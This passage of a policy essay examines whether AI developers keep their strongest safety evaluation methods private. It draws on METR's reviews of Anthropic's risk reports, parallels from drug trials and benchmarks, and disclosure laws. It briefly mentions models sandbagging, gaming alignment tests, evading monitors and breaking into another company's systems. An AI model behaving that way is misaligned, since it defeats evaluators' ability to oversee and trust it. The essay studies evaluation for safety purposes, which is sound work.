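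METR's statement doesn't show whether Anthropic redacted the best evidence because it was the best. Suppose METR had 20 pieces of non-public evidence and found 8 of them very informative, and Anthropic redacted 5 of those 8. If Anthropic redacted only 3 of the other 12, it redacted the very informative pieces at two and a half times the rate of the others. If it redacted 7 or 8 of the 12, the rates were about the same. Readers can't compare the actual rates because METR's table covers only the important evidence. The assessment still shows that readers lost most of the strongest evidence.

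METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing everything might therefore have led to more disagreement about the estimate rather than a more precise estimate. That disagreement would still have been useful, since other experts might have noticed something METR's small team missed.

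Anthropic also limited the work before anyone wrote a report. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Redactions alone would not have revealed this, because there was no finding to redact, but METR disclosed it.

A member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this too, and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these conditions don't deal properly with conflicts like this one, because the employment check misses recent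 jobs, past consulting and pending offers. It also argues that the conditions can't stop a developer from using future access to influence an evaluator.

METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It still criticised them publicly, which is some evidence that dependence on access doesn't keep it quiet. But a public complaint is weak evidence about what evaluators decide not to ask for, or about smaller organisations that couldn't survive losing a developer's cooperation.

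### A review without redactions

Just over two weeks earlier, METR had published a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, on the danger that models might pursue goals of their own in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made small changes in response to its comments, mostly to wording and clarity, but didn't change their conclusions.

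Anthropic thus had more power over the October review than over the November assessment, but used that power much less. The October review was lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. Its subject was also less useful to competitors, because a description of how a model might misbehave doesn't help another company train a better one, while an account of what speeds up research might.

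Two other METR projects help distinguish between these explanations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside four companies. METR had access to the companies' internal models, yet it said they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond the cases noted in the report. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions were some details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report, and that none of them had affected the conclusions.

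| METR's work | Subject | Non-public material | Effect of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Risks from one model | Checklist answers and the model's reasoning | None on the conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Agents acting without permission | Internal models and information at four companies | None important, except where noted |
| Review, 20 October 2026 | Misaligned goals | Anthropic's internal risk report | No redactions |
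| Assessment, 5 November 2026 | Speed of AI research | Eleven weeks of data and interviews | Most of the most informative evidence missing |

The pattern suggests that commercial value matters more than the amount of access. But there are only four cases, all from one evaluator, and each involved different people and terms. Anthropic's veto may also have influenced the reviewers in the October review before they wrote anything. A reviewer who expects the company to remove a detail might leave it out, then truthfully report that there were no redactions.

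A count of redactions misses information that a company left out of its report from the start. An earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which dealt with much the same subject as the November assessment. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, and gave only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude the details.

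Those internal tests are the closest example in these cases of a withheld method. Anthropic considers them useful enough to support a risk judgment, and outsiders can't run them. That doesn't mean they are stronger than public tests. Anthropic's researchers might find them convenient, or Anthropic might be protecting them from contamination.

The November redactions are less direct evidence about methods, because an "intermediate measurement" is a result. Still, someone at Anthropic had to work out what to measure and how. A training metric that predicts a model's later abilities would be a valuable evaluation method, and publishing its values could reveal how it works. METR doesn't say in its account whether any of the redacted measurements were metrics like this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, shows that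 access can change a judgment. After reading a private version of the company's risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Methods that evaluators bring with them

An evaluator can also lose control of its own methods by working inside a developer. The terms described above cover access, redactions and publication, but not who owns the prompts, tools and tests that an evaluator brings with it or the improvements it makes during the assessment. Anthropic lets its established partners choose their methods, and Brinsa reports that METR had sole control of its methods in the November assessment. But choosing a method doesn't by itself give an evaluator the right to use or publish it afterwards.

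Suppose METR already had an elicitation technique that solved 20 of the 48 hospital programs, then found a way to raise the score to 34 after reading the developer's training records. It could publish the original technique but perhaps not the improvement, because explaining it would reveal how the developer trains its models. METR's public methods would then be weaker than its private ones, even though METR wanted to publish everything. This is adverse selection caused by a contract, and nonprofits with the best access would be most exposed to it.

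The developer may also learn the technique, as it can from a contractor's prompts, especially if the evaluator works on the developer's hardware. Employees who watch evaluators to prevent theft of secrets would also see the evaluators' methods. That could help safety if the developer used a better test on all its models. It could also make the test less useful, because a developer that knows exactly how an evaluator looks for hidden misbehaviour can, even unintentionally, train models that pass the test and still misbehave.

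The proposed ban on working at two developers at once would also slow the spread of methods. An evaluator who improved a technique at OpenAI in January might have to wait until a four-month assessment ended before trying it at Anthropic. By then the models would probably have changed, and the confidentiality agreement might still cover the improvement. A nonprofit could assign separate teams to the two companies, but the teams might not be allowed to share what they learned.

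Goodfire has more to lose commercially than METR or Apollo. OpenAI's researchers will see what Goodfire's platform can find in their models, and OpenAI has the engineers to try to build something similar. If Goodfire worries about being copied, it may bring an older version of its tools, and then even OpenAI would not see Goodfire's best method.

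## How to tell whether public evaluations are adversely selected

To find out whether companies hide their best evaluation methods, someone has to compare the methods they publish with those they keep private, because having a motive to hide them doesn't prove that they do. Researchers have compared published and unpublished work in medicine and in parts of AI, and an experiment could directly compare the strength of published and private evaluation methods.

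| Comparison | What a difference would reveal | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Publications with a complete register | Which kinds of work stay unpublished | Drug trials |
| Old public questions with fresh private ones | Contamination | Tests of mathematics and programming |
| Published attempts with all attempts | Selective reporting of scores | A chatbot leaderboard |
| Public and private versions of one report | What redaction and editing remove | Anthropic's risk reports |
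| Public and private methods on the same model | Which methods are stronger | Nowhere yet, it seems |

Nobody seems to have used any of the five tests to study the strength of safety evaluation methods. Only the comparison of report versions seems to have been applied to safety evaluation at all, and it looked at evidence and wording.

### Publications and a complete register

A drug company that wants approval in the United States must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Researchers can therefore treat the FDA's files as a list of every trial and look for each one in the medical journals.

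In 2008 a group led by the psychiatrist Erick Turner did this for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome* repeats the counts. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials with positive results. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, but only 51% of all 74 were. The drugs' effect also looked 32% larger in the published trials than in the full set, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*.

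*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals with the same conclusion the FDA had reached, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones did. The drugs' standardized effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals, a gap half as large as the one for the older drugs.

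New rules may explain the improvement, since companies had to register trials from 2005 and a 2007 law made them report results. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, and a large trial may be harder to leave unpublished. Thirty trials are too few to separate these explanations.

Researchers can't run this test on evaluation methods because it requires a list of every method that developers and evaluators hold, with a measure of each one's strength, and no such list exists. If a list showed that holders had published 12 of 20 weak methods and only 5 of 20 strong ones, that would be fairly direct evidence of adverse selection.

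A register of evaluation results would be easier to compile, and it could reveal some selection of methods too. An alarming result is bad news for a developer, much as a failed trial is for a drug company, and stronger methods produce alarming results more often. Suppose a developer runs 100 strong tests, of which 60 find something dangerous, and 100 weak tests, of which 20 do. If it publishes every reassuring result and half of the alarming ones, it publishes 70 strong tests and 90 weak ones, and 30 of the 40 unpublished tests are strong. This happens even though the developer withheld results only to avoid embarrassment, with no intention of protecting its methods.

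Even an official register can mislead if it has gaps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* describes a request to the FDA for its files on six antidepressants. The files left out trials run after each drug was approved. They also lacked the average improvement in patients for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the missing averages for four of the nine on a drug company's website.

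A register of methods would have a further problem, because methods, unlike trials, have no clear beginning and end. A developer could list thirty versions of a prompt as thirty methods or as one. If it had published only one version, it would look secretive if it listed them separately but open if it listed them together. Whoever ran the register would have to decide what counts as one method before seeing what holders had published.

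Public reports alone can't show how unpublished evaluations differ from them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Its main result also relies on public information. For 154 of the 179 findings that suggested a significant risk, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed the problem without saying so.

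### Old questions and fresh ones

If a model does much better on a benchmark's public questions than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, it has probably memorised some answers.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) made this comparison using GSM1k, a private set of arithmetic problems written for the study to resemble GSM8K, a popular public set. Some families of models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of memorisation. Those models are now out of date, but the design still works for harder subjects.

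*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), from the company Scale AI, builds the comparison into the benchmark. It contains 1,865 programming problems from 41 software projects. The problems from 11 projects are public. Scale AI keeps another 12 projects in reserve, and the remaining 18 are private code from startups that agreed to take part. Scale AI publishes models' scores on the startups' problems but not the problems.

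A gap between public and private scores can have causes other than memorisation. The startups' code may be harder or more unusual. To check, evaluators can test a model whose training ended before the public questions appeared. It can't have memorised them, so if it shows the same gap, the private questions are probably harder.

Another possible cause is a leak in the test environment. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, changes SWE-Bench Pro's official setup so that models can't read the correct answers in the projects' change history. A model that looks up an answer during the test gets a high score even if its training data is uncontaminated. If the leak affects only the public problems, its effect on the comparison will look like memorisation.

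Small question sets also make the comparison unreliable. Suppose a model solves 70% of the old questions and 58% of the new ones. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance if each set has 200 questions, but it could easily be if each has 50.

Even a perfect version of this test can detect contamination but not weak methods, because the evaluator uses the same method on both sets. If a developer had a private prompt that added 10 points everywhere, the scores would be 80% and 68%, but the gap would still be 12 points, so nobody could tell from it that the prompt existed.

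The two problems also push scores in opposite directions. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, and weak elicitation makes it look less capable. Suppose a model solves 20 of the 48 hospital programs, 5 of them from memory, and a better method would have let it solve 5 others without memorization. The score of 20 is correct only because the two errors cancel. An evaluator who replaced the leaked programs but kept the weak method would report 15 and underestimate the danger. Fresh questions are still useful, but they don't guarantee a strong test.

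### Counting unreported attempts

Someone who tries many times and publishes one result can mislead people without saying anything false. An auditor can detect this by finding out how many attempts there were.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Companies and journalists take the resulting public ranking seriously. Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons directly from the site.

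"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site. The version on the leaderboard also didn't have to match the one customers could use.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If a version's true rating is $\mu$ and random error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the highest of $N$ independent ratings is on average

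$$\mu + e_N\sigma,$$

where $e_N$ is about 0.85 for three versions and about 2.0 for 27. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions would look about 20 points better than it really was. Real versions differ, so part of Meta's gain from choosing would have been genuine. To check the effect in practice, Singh and colleagues put private versions of their own on the Arena, and they found that choosing the best does raise the rating.

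Developers that test a model for dangerous abilities are usually tempted to publish the lowest score. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of the 48 hospital programs on any run. It solves about 19 on average, but a developer that runs the test five times and reports the lowest score will report about 15. If the five runs use different methods, the lowest score will also tend to come from the weakest method, so a developer that reports only that score will tend to publish only the weakest method.

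An auditor can mistake legitimate attempts for suspicious ones. Developers have good reasons to test unfinished models, and a company that drops 26 of them may only be choosing which one to finish. Identifying private models is also difficult. The data Singh and colleagues collected included models' answers about their identity, and a model can be wrong about who made it.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models. They disclose this, and much of the data is public, but a competitor has a reason to look harder for some problems than for others.

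The bigger obstacle for safety evaluation is that a developer can test a model on its own servers without leaving a public trace. Outsiders could find the private models on the Arena because its visitors were voting on them. Even there, public records were incomplete. The Arena officially listed only 47 of its 243 public models as retired, while Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had quietly dropped out. To find tests run on a developer's own servers, an auditor would need the developer's computing logs and would still have to work out which jobs were evaluations.

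### Two versions of one report

When a company redacts a report, someone who has read both versions can judge whether the missing material would have changed a reader's mind. METR did this with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

According to Brinsa's quotations, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI was greatly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

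The wording matters because, as Cotra explains, a doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3 (an invented but modest figure), there would be about a 46% chance that the true speedup was above 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance somewhat. The public sentence is consistent with the central estimate, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that the models were clearly below the threshold, whereas METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed it.

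This is good evidence that the public version left out some relevant uncertainty, and the omission made Anthropic look safer. It is weak evidence of a pattern, because it concerns one conclusion in a very long report. To look for a pattern, a reviewer would have to list every claim that differs between the versions and record whether the public wording is more reassuring, less reassuring or neither. The reviewer could also randomly assign half of a panel of experts to read the public version and half to read the private one, then ask each expert how likely a catastrophe is. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much the missing material matters, without relying on one reviewer's opinion.

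METR has compared a public report with a fuller version before. For its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages missing from the public one and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

Access to the underlying evidence can also expose ordinary mistakes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR also thought the survey had too few participants and the report's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion, although it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. None of these problems involved hiding a strong method, so a reviewer who finds that a public summary differs from the evidence behind it should consider carelessness as well as secrecy.

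Anthropic has tried using an AI model as the reader. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether a draft of the August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure of Claude's conflict of interest. This is a promising way to find omissions because a model can search far more material than a small team can. But Anthropic trained the reviewer and decided what it could access, so outsiders shouldn't put much weight on a favourable review.

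Comparing the public and private versions won't reveal anything the company never wrote down, because the company writes both. The company may also have the right to redact the comparison. METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In its November assessment, though, METR noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

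Readers without access have to make an assumption about what was left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz found the public version moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". He also found several of its arguments hard to judge as an outsider.

### Giving public and private methods the same model

The most direct test would give public and private methods the same model, effort and access, and count what each finds. Some existing experiments include parts of this test. METR's comparison of Claude Code with its own scaffold kept the model and tasks the same, but both scaffolds were public. The sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues used hidden abilities that its organisers knew about, but it had only one team of investigators and didn't compare public with private methods.

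A full trial would need an organiser, perhaps a government institute, that no developer controls and that holders trust with their secrets. The organiser would fix a date and list all the methods that holders had published by then and, separately, all those they had kept private. It would then draw ten methods at random from each list.

Every method would need instructions that a competent outsider could follow, and the holders of private methods would have to write theirs for the trial. They would probably also need to answer questions, since much of elicitation is skill that is hard to write down. Whoever developed the public methods should give the same amount of help, or the trial would partly measure how well each method was taught.

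Next, the organiser would recruit 20 teams with similar experience and assign each team one method by lottery. If each developer ran its own method, the private methods would benefit from the developers' best engineers, and nobody could tell whether the results came from the method or the people. With a lottery, one group could still get better teams, but only by chance.

The model would have 40 flaws that the organiser knew about and the teams didn't. If these flaws came from a developer's internal testing, the developer's private methods would have an unfair advantage, because they would already have found many of them. Using flaws from published reports would give the public methods the same advantage. The organiser could instead plant flaws by training the model, as researchers have done with password-locked abilities. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones,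 so it would be better to mix them with flaws found by a separate group that uses neither set of methods.

All the teams would get the same working hours, token limit and access. The choice of budget could still decide the winner, since some methods beat a simple prompt only after many attempts. The organiser should therefore repeat the trial with a larger budget. The trial should also be run once with prompts only and once with fine-tuning, because a developer's method may rely on access that outsiders rarely get.

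Judges would score the findings without knowing which kind of method produced them. Someone else would first rewrite each team's report in a standard form, because a tool's name or a familiar style of prompt could reveal the method. Two judges would then try to reproduce each reported flaw. They would count false alarms, since a method that flags everything as dangerous would catch all 40 flaws on the organiser's list. They would also record real flaws that weren't on the list, because otherwise the scores would leave out the best findings from the most original methods.

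Suppose the private methods miss 10 of the 40 flaws on average and the public ones miss 22, with equally few false alarms. This would be strong evidence for adverse selection, because the model, budget and access were the same and a lottery had chosen both the teams and the methods.

The result would still be uncertain. If methods within each group typically differ from their average by about 8 flaws, the 95% interval for the private methods' 12-flaw lead runs from about 4.5 to 19.5. With three methods in each group instead of ten, it would run from about −6 to 30, so the trial couldn't show which group was better. Adding more flaws wouldn't help much, because it would only make the measurements of the chosen methods more precise, without providing information about other methods. The trial therefore needs many methods, which makes it expensive.

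The organiser should also report how many flaws only the private methods found, because the averages could mislead. If the ten public methods together found 39 of the flaws, an evaluator who used all ten would lose very little from the secrecy of the private ones, even if a typical private method was much stronger. The averages could also be almost equal, as in the earlier threshold example where holders kept both their worst and their best methods private, even though the private methods found flaws that no public method could.

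### If the developer chooses the methods

Suppose a developer has 20 private methods. Five of them find 18 flaws each, five find 28, five find 34, and five find all 40, so the average is 30. The organiser asks for ten methods and lets the developer choose. The public methods still find 18 on average.

| Who chooses the ten private methods | Average flaws found | Lead over public methods |
|---|---|---|
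| The organiser, by lottery | About 30 | About 12 |
| A developer that wants public tests to look adequate | 23 | 5 |
| A company that wants to attract customers | 37 | 19 |

A lottery would produce an average between 26 and 34 about 95% of the time. A developer that submitted its ten weakest methods would reduce the lead to 5 flaws, which could be due to chance in a trial of this size. The organiser would then find no clear evidence of adverse selection, even though the developer was withholding ten methods that find at least 34 flaws each.

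Blind scoring, equal budgets and random assignment of teams wouldn't reveal this selection. All the methods in the trial would be genuine, and the teams would measure them correctly, but the results would apply only to the ten methods the developer was willing to show.

The developer could also do this by accident, by choosing methods that are easy to explain, already well documented or no longer commercially important. Older methods fit all three descriptions and are probably weaker. A trial with volunteers has the same problem on a larger scale, because the holders of the most valuable methods have the most reason not to volunteer.

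### When nobody knows how many private methods exist

A lottery works only if the organiser has a complete list of methods. If a developer has 20 methods but discloses only 10, a trial that draws at random from those 10 will be just as biased as if the developer had chosen them openly. Undisclosed methods also undermine a register and make an audit of unreported attempts incomplete.

Public evidence may not show that anything is missing. Medical statisticians sometimes look for missing trials by plotting published results against trial size. Results from small trials vary a lot, so if companies hide the disappointing ones, the remaining small trials tend to look unusually good. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* drew these plots for the 12 drugs in the 2008 study and found this pattern for none of them. Yet when the effects were estimated from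 the FDA's files instead, they were lower for every drug, by between 10% and 41%.

Statisticians keep improving tests for reporting bias. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* applies a new one to the same antidepressant trials, where the FDA's files had already revealed strong bias. No equivalent files exist for evaluation methods, so nobody could check whether a statistical test for hidden methods gave the right answer.

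Seeing a few private methods doesn't help much either. Suppose the public methods have an average strength of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an auditor sees five private methods that average 70. If those five are the only private methods, private methods are clearly stronger on average. But if there are 100, the other 95 could average anywhere from 0 to 100, so the average for all private methods could be anywhere from 3.5 to 98.5. The company might have shown its five best methods to impress the auditor, or five it no longer cared about.

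Two auditors could estimate the total by a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the auditors search a developer independently, and one finds 12 private methods and the other finds 10, including 4 that the first also found. The first auditor found 4 of the second's 10, or 40%, which suggests that the 12 are about 40% of the total. That makes roughly

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

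private methods, of which the auditors have seen 18 between them.

This estimate assumes that every method is equally easy to find. Some will be named and documented in a shared folder, while others will exist only as the habits of a few engineers, who may not think of them as methods. Both auditors will tend to find the well-documented ones, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If a developer keeps its strongest techniques within a small team that neither auditor interviews, those techniques won't be among the 30.

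## Which disclosure mechanisms could help

Auditors may miss a technique that only a small team knows about, but a government can order the company to describe it. Few enacted or proposed laws require this. Most require developers to publish results, and those that cover methods usually require disclosure to officials, not the public.

### Reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments for new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers may remove trade secrets but must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they removed and why. New York's similar RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also requires large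 developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined. A developer that had tried only the bare instruction in the hospital example could probably comply by reporting 4 programs out of 48.

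The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. Signatories must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, bring in independent evaluators, and give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, of which the public gets at most a summary.

The Code also requires "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues note that it doesn't define the term and that experts don't agree on which methods qualify. Private methods make the term harder to define, because it could mean either the best published method or the best method anyone has. The AI Office could choose the second meaning, since it reads reports from several developers. It could then hold them all to the standard of the best, though outsiders still wouldn't know what that standard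 was.

The main US federal proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier. To get a licence, a verifier would have to give the government a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methodologies, and how it will keep them up to date.

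According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), verifiers could see a developer's unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. They would publish audit reports and a transparency report for each new model, but could redact trade secrets from both. An elicitation technique that also improves a product would very likely qualify as a trade secret.

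| Law or code | Status | What the public gets | Who sees methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Framework and summaries of results | Nobody outside, beyond an outline |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, due to start in January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted | Framework | Auditors, to some extent |
| Code of Practice (EU) | In use by its signatories | Summaries, where needed | The AI Office and outside evaluators |
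| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026 | Framework, redacted reports and audits | Licensed verifiers, and officials for the verifiers' own methods |

The bill's licensing rules could improve methods more than its publication rules. A verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had approved proved too dangerous. It would keep the licence if it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to find better methods but no reason to publish them, since a better method would help them keep a licence that competitors might lose.

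The bill would also stop states from adding their own requirements in this area, including any duty to publish methods. OpenAI supports it, but the bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows only its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

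The White House has moved faster on a different matter, security incidents. On 9 October it required developers to report them, after Anthropic had reported some that involved government systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Incident reports can expose a weak test indirectly. If a model breaks into a real system a month after its developer judged that it couldn't, people will ask how the developer tested it.

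Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit.

Requiring developers to publish results can lead them to use worse methods. Suppose a developer can run a weak test, which finds a danger 20% of the time, or a strong one, which finds it 60% of the time. Finding the danger early is worth 5 to the developer. If it can keep the result private, the strong test is worth 3 on average and the weak one 1. Now suppose it must publish, and each alarming result does 8 worth of damage through bad press and lost sales. The strong test is then worth −1.8 on average and the weak one −0.6, so the developer prefers the weak test.

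A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish how hard they tried: the token limit, the number of attempts, the number of prompts they tested, and whether they fine-tuned the model. For example, a developer could report "20 out of 48, with five attempts per program and no fine-tuning" without revealing any prompts, and readers would learn much more than they would from the score alone.

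### Sharing in confidence

A developer that won't publish a method might still show it to a government institute. The institute could run the method on other developers' models, compare it with public methods, and tell the public only how many more flaws the private method found. This would help most when several companies hold different good methods. If four methods each find 60% of a model's flaws, and their misses are independent, together they find about 97%. Real methods tend to miss the same flaws, so the gain would be smaller.

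In Ding's model, a confidential channel also makes rivals less likely to speed up. But each member of a sharing group gains from the others' methods no matter what it contributes, so each is tempted to contribute something mediocre. To discourage this, the institute could test the contributions and give each member access only to methods about as strong as its own.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests the most advanced models, but in 2026 it briefly lost access to some of them. In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, which it had never done before (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them.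 A senior US official explained that the developers are American companies and that this is the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The US then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that testing before release would continue. But he warns in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) that a country reliant on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

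If a developer stops sending models to an institute, the institute can keep the methods it has already learned, but it can't use them on that developer's models before release. After release, it may have no better access than a customer. Sharing methods therefore doesn't replace a legal right to test models.

The United States has a similar office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under an earlier Senate bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the most powerful models would have to undergo testing by the Department of Energy before their developers could sell them. Compulsory testing would give officials access and results, but they would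 still need good methods of their own.

Companies could also share methods with each other. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test models before release. Elon Musk has suggested that rivals, including Chinese companies, test each other's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find problems, but they also have reason to exaggerate them and to save their best techniques for their own products.

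Competition law may also deter rival companies from exchanging secrets. The US law that supports sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). A new law could explicitly protect the exchange of safety methods.

Even successful sharing between developers and officials could leave the public worse informed. If both have excellent private methods, they have less reason to improve the public ones, and outsiders may find it harder to tell when officials are wrong.

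### Public evidence or tiered access

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra argues for publishing as much as possible. She focuses mostly on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should produce new evidence and let other people judge it.

She argues that companies learn from each other mainly through publications. People have tried to set up private sharing between developers, but she says it is very difficult. Researchers at AI companies read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how to monitor and train models, but the documents rarely contain enough detail for them to copy what works.

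Publication also lets scientists outside the industry take part. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain much less than company employees from fast progress, so they might want stricter standards. Publication exposes evaluators to criticism too. If an evaluator publishes only a conclusion, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a careless one, and a company can hire whichever evaluator is friendliest.

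Tiered access would let different people see different amounts of detail. The public might get the procedure and results, vetted researchers the transcripts, and a government institute the most dangerous details. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure for risk assessments in a paper that draws on a workshop with 22 experts. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) base the case for private test material on preventing misuse and keeping tests valid.

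Cotra's own essay gives some support to the worry about validity. She notes that it is hard to tell whether models score well on alignment tests because they are safe or because training taught them to game the tests.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different tests. Cotra's arguments are strong for accounts of how an AI agent evaded its monitors, which are of little use to someone who wants to make a weapon, but much weaker for virology. Once a test is over, protecting its validity is seldom a reason to hide the evidence behind a conclusion.

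Concerns about misuse or test validity don't justify hiding a harmless technique because it is profitable. But a tiered system would let developers hide such techniques too unless somebody checked the reason for each restriction. A developer could put a good general-purpose scaffold in the most restricted tier along with its virology prompts, and the public could not tell which was restricted for profit.

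Full openness is also difficult for people who believe in it. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its report included an appendix on methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra cites limited capacity and the need to negotiate over intellectual property as reasons such reports can't be perfectly open. So even a nonprofit with little to sell may publish more of its evidence than of its method.

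### What people do with partial information

Tiered access would leave most readers with partial information, which could be misleading or nearly as good as full information. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated market for AI systems. Participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds, such as judging whether a hotel review was fake. In each round they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. A system's quality depended on its accuracy and its data quality, which represented how well it would handle new cases.

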